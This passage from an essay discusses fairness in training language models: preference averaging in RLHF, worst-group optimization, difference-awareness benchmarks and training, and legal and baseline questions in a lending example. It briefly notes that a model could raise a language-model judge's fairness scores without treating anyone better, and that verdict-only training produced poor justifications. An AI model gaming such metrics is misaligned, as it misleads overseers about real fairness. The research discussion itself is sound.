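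Researchers have adapted the idea to language models. Developers often train these models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, training a reward model to predict those preferences, and then training the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, averaging their preferences favours the majority. In an experiment in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), standard training matched the best-served group's preferences 56.2% of the time and the worst-served group's 40.3%. Learning separate rewards for each set of preferences cut the gap from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

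That reduction in the gap does not show whether each group improved or which group is now worst served. The two minority groups rose to 68.8% and 73.1%, while the majority gained only 7.3 points. These figures imply that the majority, at about 63.5%, became the worst-served group, even though every group was better off than before.

The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly increases the weight on whichever demographic group the model serves worst. On one benchmark, this method narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% without lowering average performance. A similar technique in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raised the lowest-scoring group's success rate from 33.9% to 39.6%, but the groups were sets of maths problems, not people.

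Training for the worst-off group is less reliable when that group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines a method that learns a reward model for each group and then trains for the group with the lowest reward. As the minority's share of the data shrank, the method produced worse answers for the minority. With few examples, the reward model gives a poor estimate of what the group wants, so the method can fail the groups that most need it.

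Other developers impose fairness criteria on the reward model itself. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) imposes several, including equal outcomes between groups and counterfactual fairness. The problems with these criteria can carry over to a model trained on them.

### When treating groups alike is the mistake

For some questions, a model gives a wrong answer if it treats groups alike. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness". They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Half require the model to distinguish between groups, and half require it to treat them the same. One score measures how often a model recognises a relevant difference. Another falls if the model also distinguishes between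 groups when it shouldn't.

They tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but no better at recognising relevant differences. Telling models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognising these differences. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might deny it after this instruction. An objective that rewarded identical answers for every group would presumably encourage the same mistake.

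More recent work suggests that models can often recognise the differences if a prompt has them first decide whether a case calls for different treatment and only then answer the question. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and found it the best of five in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But the models often got the first step badly wrong. Half the questions in each test called for different treatment, yet GPT-5.6 Luna classified 97% of the questions about affirmative action and 11% of the questions about cultural appropriation as calling for it. In two of the four tests, supplying the correct answer to the first step made little difference to the final answers.

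In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on the first step. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. Nearly all the improvement came from cases where groups should be treated alike, because before training the model had classified almost 89% of cases as ones where differences mattered. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of suitable answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%.

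Training for correct verdicts also produced worse reasons, which an objective that scored only the verdict would not have penalized. In one example, the model correctly concluded that a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but justified this by claiming that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues had to find such explanations and retrain the model on better ones, which reduced the number of such cases by 72.6%.

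Difference awareness is also hard to score. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on the affirmative action questions with 22 combinations of prompts, and the model's score for recognising relevant differences ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. The right answers are also open to dispute. The benchmark counts it as correct to favour greater efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, and many people would disagree. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the tests whose values they share. They also intend the questions for evaluating models, not training them.

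### Choosing groups, traits and baselines

Constitutive judgement has much the same weakness when used as an objective. To train a model to avoid acting wrongly on what makes up group B, developers would need to know whether each decision was wrong, and thick constructivism can't determine that without a moral theory. They could ask a language model to judge, but its scores depend so heavily on wording that the lender's model could easily improve them without treating anyone better.

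The law in force in 2026 doesn't supply the missing number either. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems that are likely to cause significant harm to a person or a "group of persons". Straitouri and colleagues count more than 35 uses of the word "harm" in the Act, but its list of definitions doesn't include the word. A regulator applying the ban to a group would still have to decide whose losses to count and what to compare them with.

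Constitutive accounts can help with those decisions. If B is a social position that banks helped to create, developers have a reason to put B on the list of protected groups. They also have a reason to check B's members with short records separately, since the new model could otherwise offset those members' losses by approving more people with long records.

The constitutive account can also give a reason to change the baseline. If short records are part of the position that past refusals created, the old rule is a poor standard, because it also penalized short records. The developers might instead compare the new model with the one that counts rent payments, which would approve 620 of B's applicants. To match that figure while still approving 90% of applicants with long records, the lender would have to approve about 43% of those with short records instead of 37%.
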